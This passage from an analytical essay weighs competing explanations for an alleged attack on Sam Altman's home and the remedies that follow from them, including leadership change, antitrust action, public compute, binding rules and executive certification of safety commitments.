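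The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) describes the suspect's posts from January to March, which predicted extinction, and his December message that it was "time to actually act". He therefore held his beliefs months before the New Yorker article came out. The article might still have affected his choice of target or date, but nothing in the complaint, as reported, suggests that it did. A man angry about Altman's dishonesty would also have had little reason to carry the names of other companies' executives.

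The posts clearly express both fear of extinction and resentment of power. One says humanity is taking the risk "because a few insecure men at the top decided so" and complains that others have already made the choice. Neither feeling explains why he allegedly turned to violence when millions of people with similar worries did not. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development and whose online forum he had joined, condemned the attack and said its moderators had warned him about one of his messages.

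Newton's argument works better as an explanation of public anger than of one man's crime. He also had an answer to Lehane. In Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, he pointed out that Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a warning about extinction in 2023. If such warnings were at fault, the executives helped to spread them. (Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.)

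Wright distinguished cause from blame most carefully. He thought that writers are not morally responsible when a reader commits violence they never encouraged, whether they work for the New Yorker or warn of extinction, but that it is fair to ask whether certain words make violence more likely. Most people in the dispute tended to find the cause in something they already opposed. Lehane's explanation discredited some of the people demanding tighter limits on his company, while Wright and Newton, who already wanted more regulation, found another reason for it.

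### What each explanation leads people to demand

If the trouble is Altman's character, the natural remedies are his resignation, a lawsuit or a more trustworthy successor. Musk asked the court to replace Altman and to make OpenAI's for-profit arm pay up to $180 billion to its non-profit parent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). The payment might have changed the company more than replacing Altman would have, but the trial became "a battle over character and credibility", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). After Musk lost, Axios judged that Altman had emerged in a stronger position, while critics of the industry said the case showed the need for alternatives to a handful of powerful companies.

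Removing a disgraced founder can let his company escape scrutiny, because a successor might enjoy a year of goodwill while facing the same pressures. The reason for the dismissal would also matter. Wright cites a Wall Street Journal report that people with a stake in OpenAI were increasingly talking about replacing Altman, and guesses that insiders became more willing to criticize him once the company was losing ground to Anthropic. If that is why investors turned against him, they would probably choose a successor they expected to catch up with Anthropic.

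Praise for a good leader can have a similar effect. After Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview, the investor Brad Gerstner said on the podcast *All-In* that the company "didn't need government to hold their hand". Wright objected that, without government involvement, the next such decision is left to whoever happens to run the company with the next dangerous model. He also noted that Gerstner's firm has stakes worth billions in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

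People who blame the industry's structure ask for antitrust action, public compute, binding rules or agreements between rivals. Some of these remedies could work against others. Forcing Amazon or Microsoft to give up their stakes in AI laboratories might loosen the suppliers' hold, but it could make the race more dangerous if it produced more independent laboratories, since extra teams usually increase the danger in the 2013 model. Public compute, meaning computers that a government owns and lends out, would help academics test models without a company's permission, but it would add a competitor if a new laboratory used it to train a frontier model.

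Agreements between rivals would reduce the pressure more directly. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, so companies may need a government's permission to slow down together. Binding rules avoid that problem within one country because they apply to every company. They also have the clearest support in the polls of any remedy, at least when they don't involve other countries.

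Structural explanations let executives blame the system for their own choices, and a company's lobbying is a good test of whether its leader is doing so. Altman wrote in his April post that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. Newton replied by listing what OpenAI had done about actual laws. It lobbied against a California bill on safety standards, which the governor vetoed, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Greg Brockman, its president, gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes various AI regulations, according to Wright. OpenAI has since called for shared limits, but its lobbying on the next bill will be better evidence of its intentions.

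Reformers can both punish individuals and change the rules. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, prosecutors charged its leading executives, and Congress passed a law requiring the heads of public companies to personally certify their companies' accounts. A similar law for AI could require a chief executive to certify that safety researchers had received the compute the company promised them. A chief executive who signed a false statement would be held personally responsible, and the requirement would also apply to their successor.
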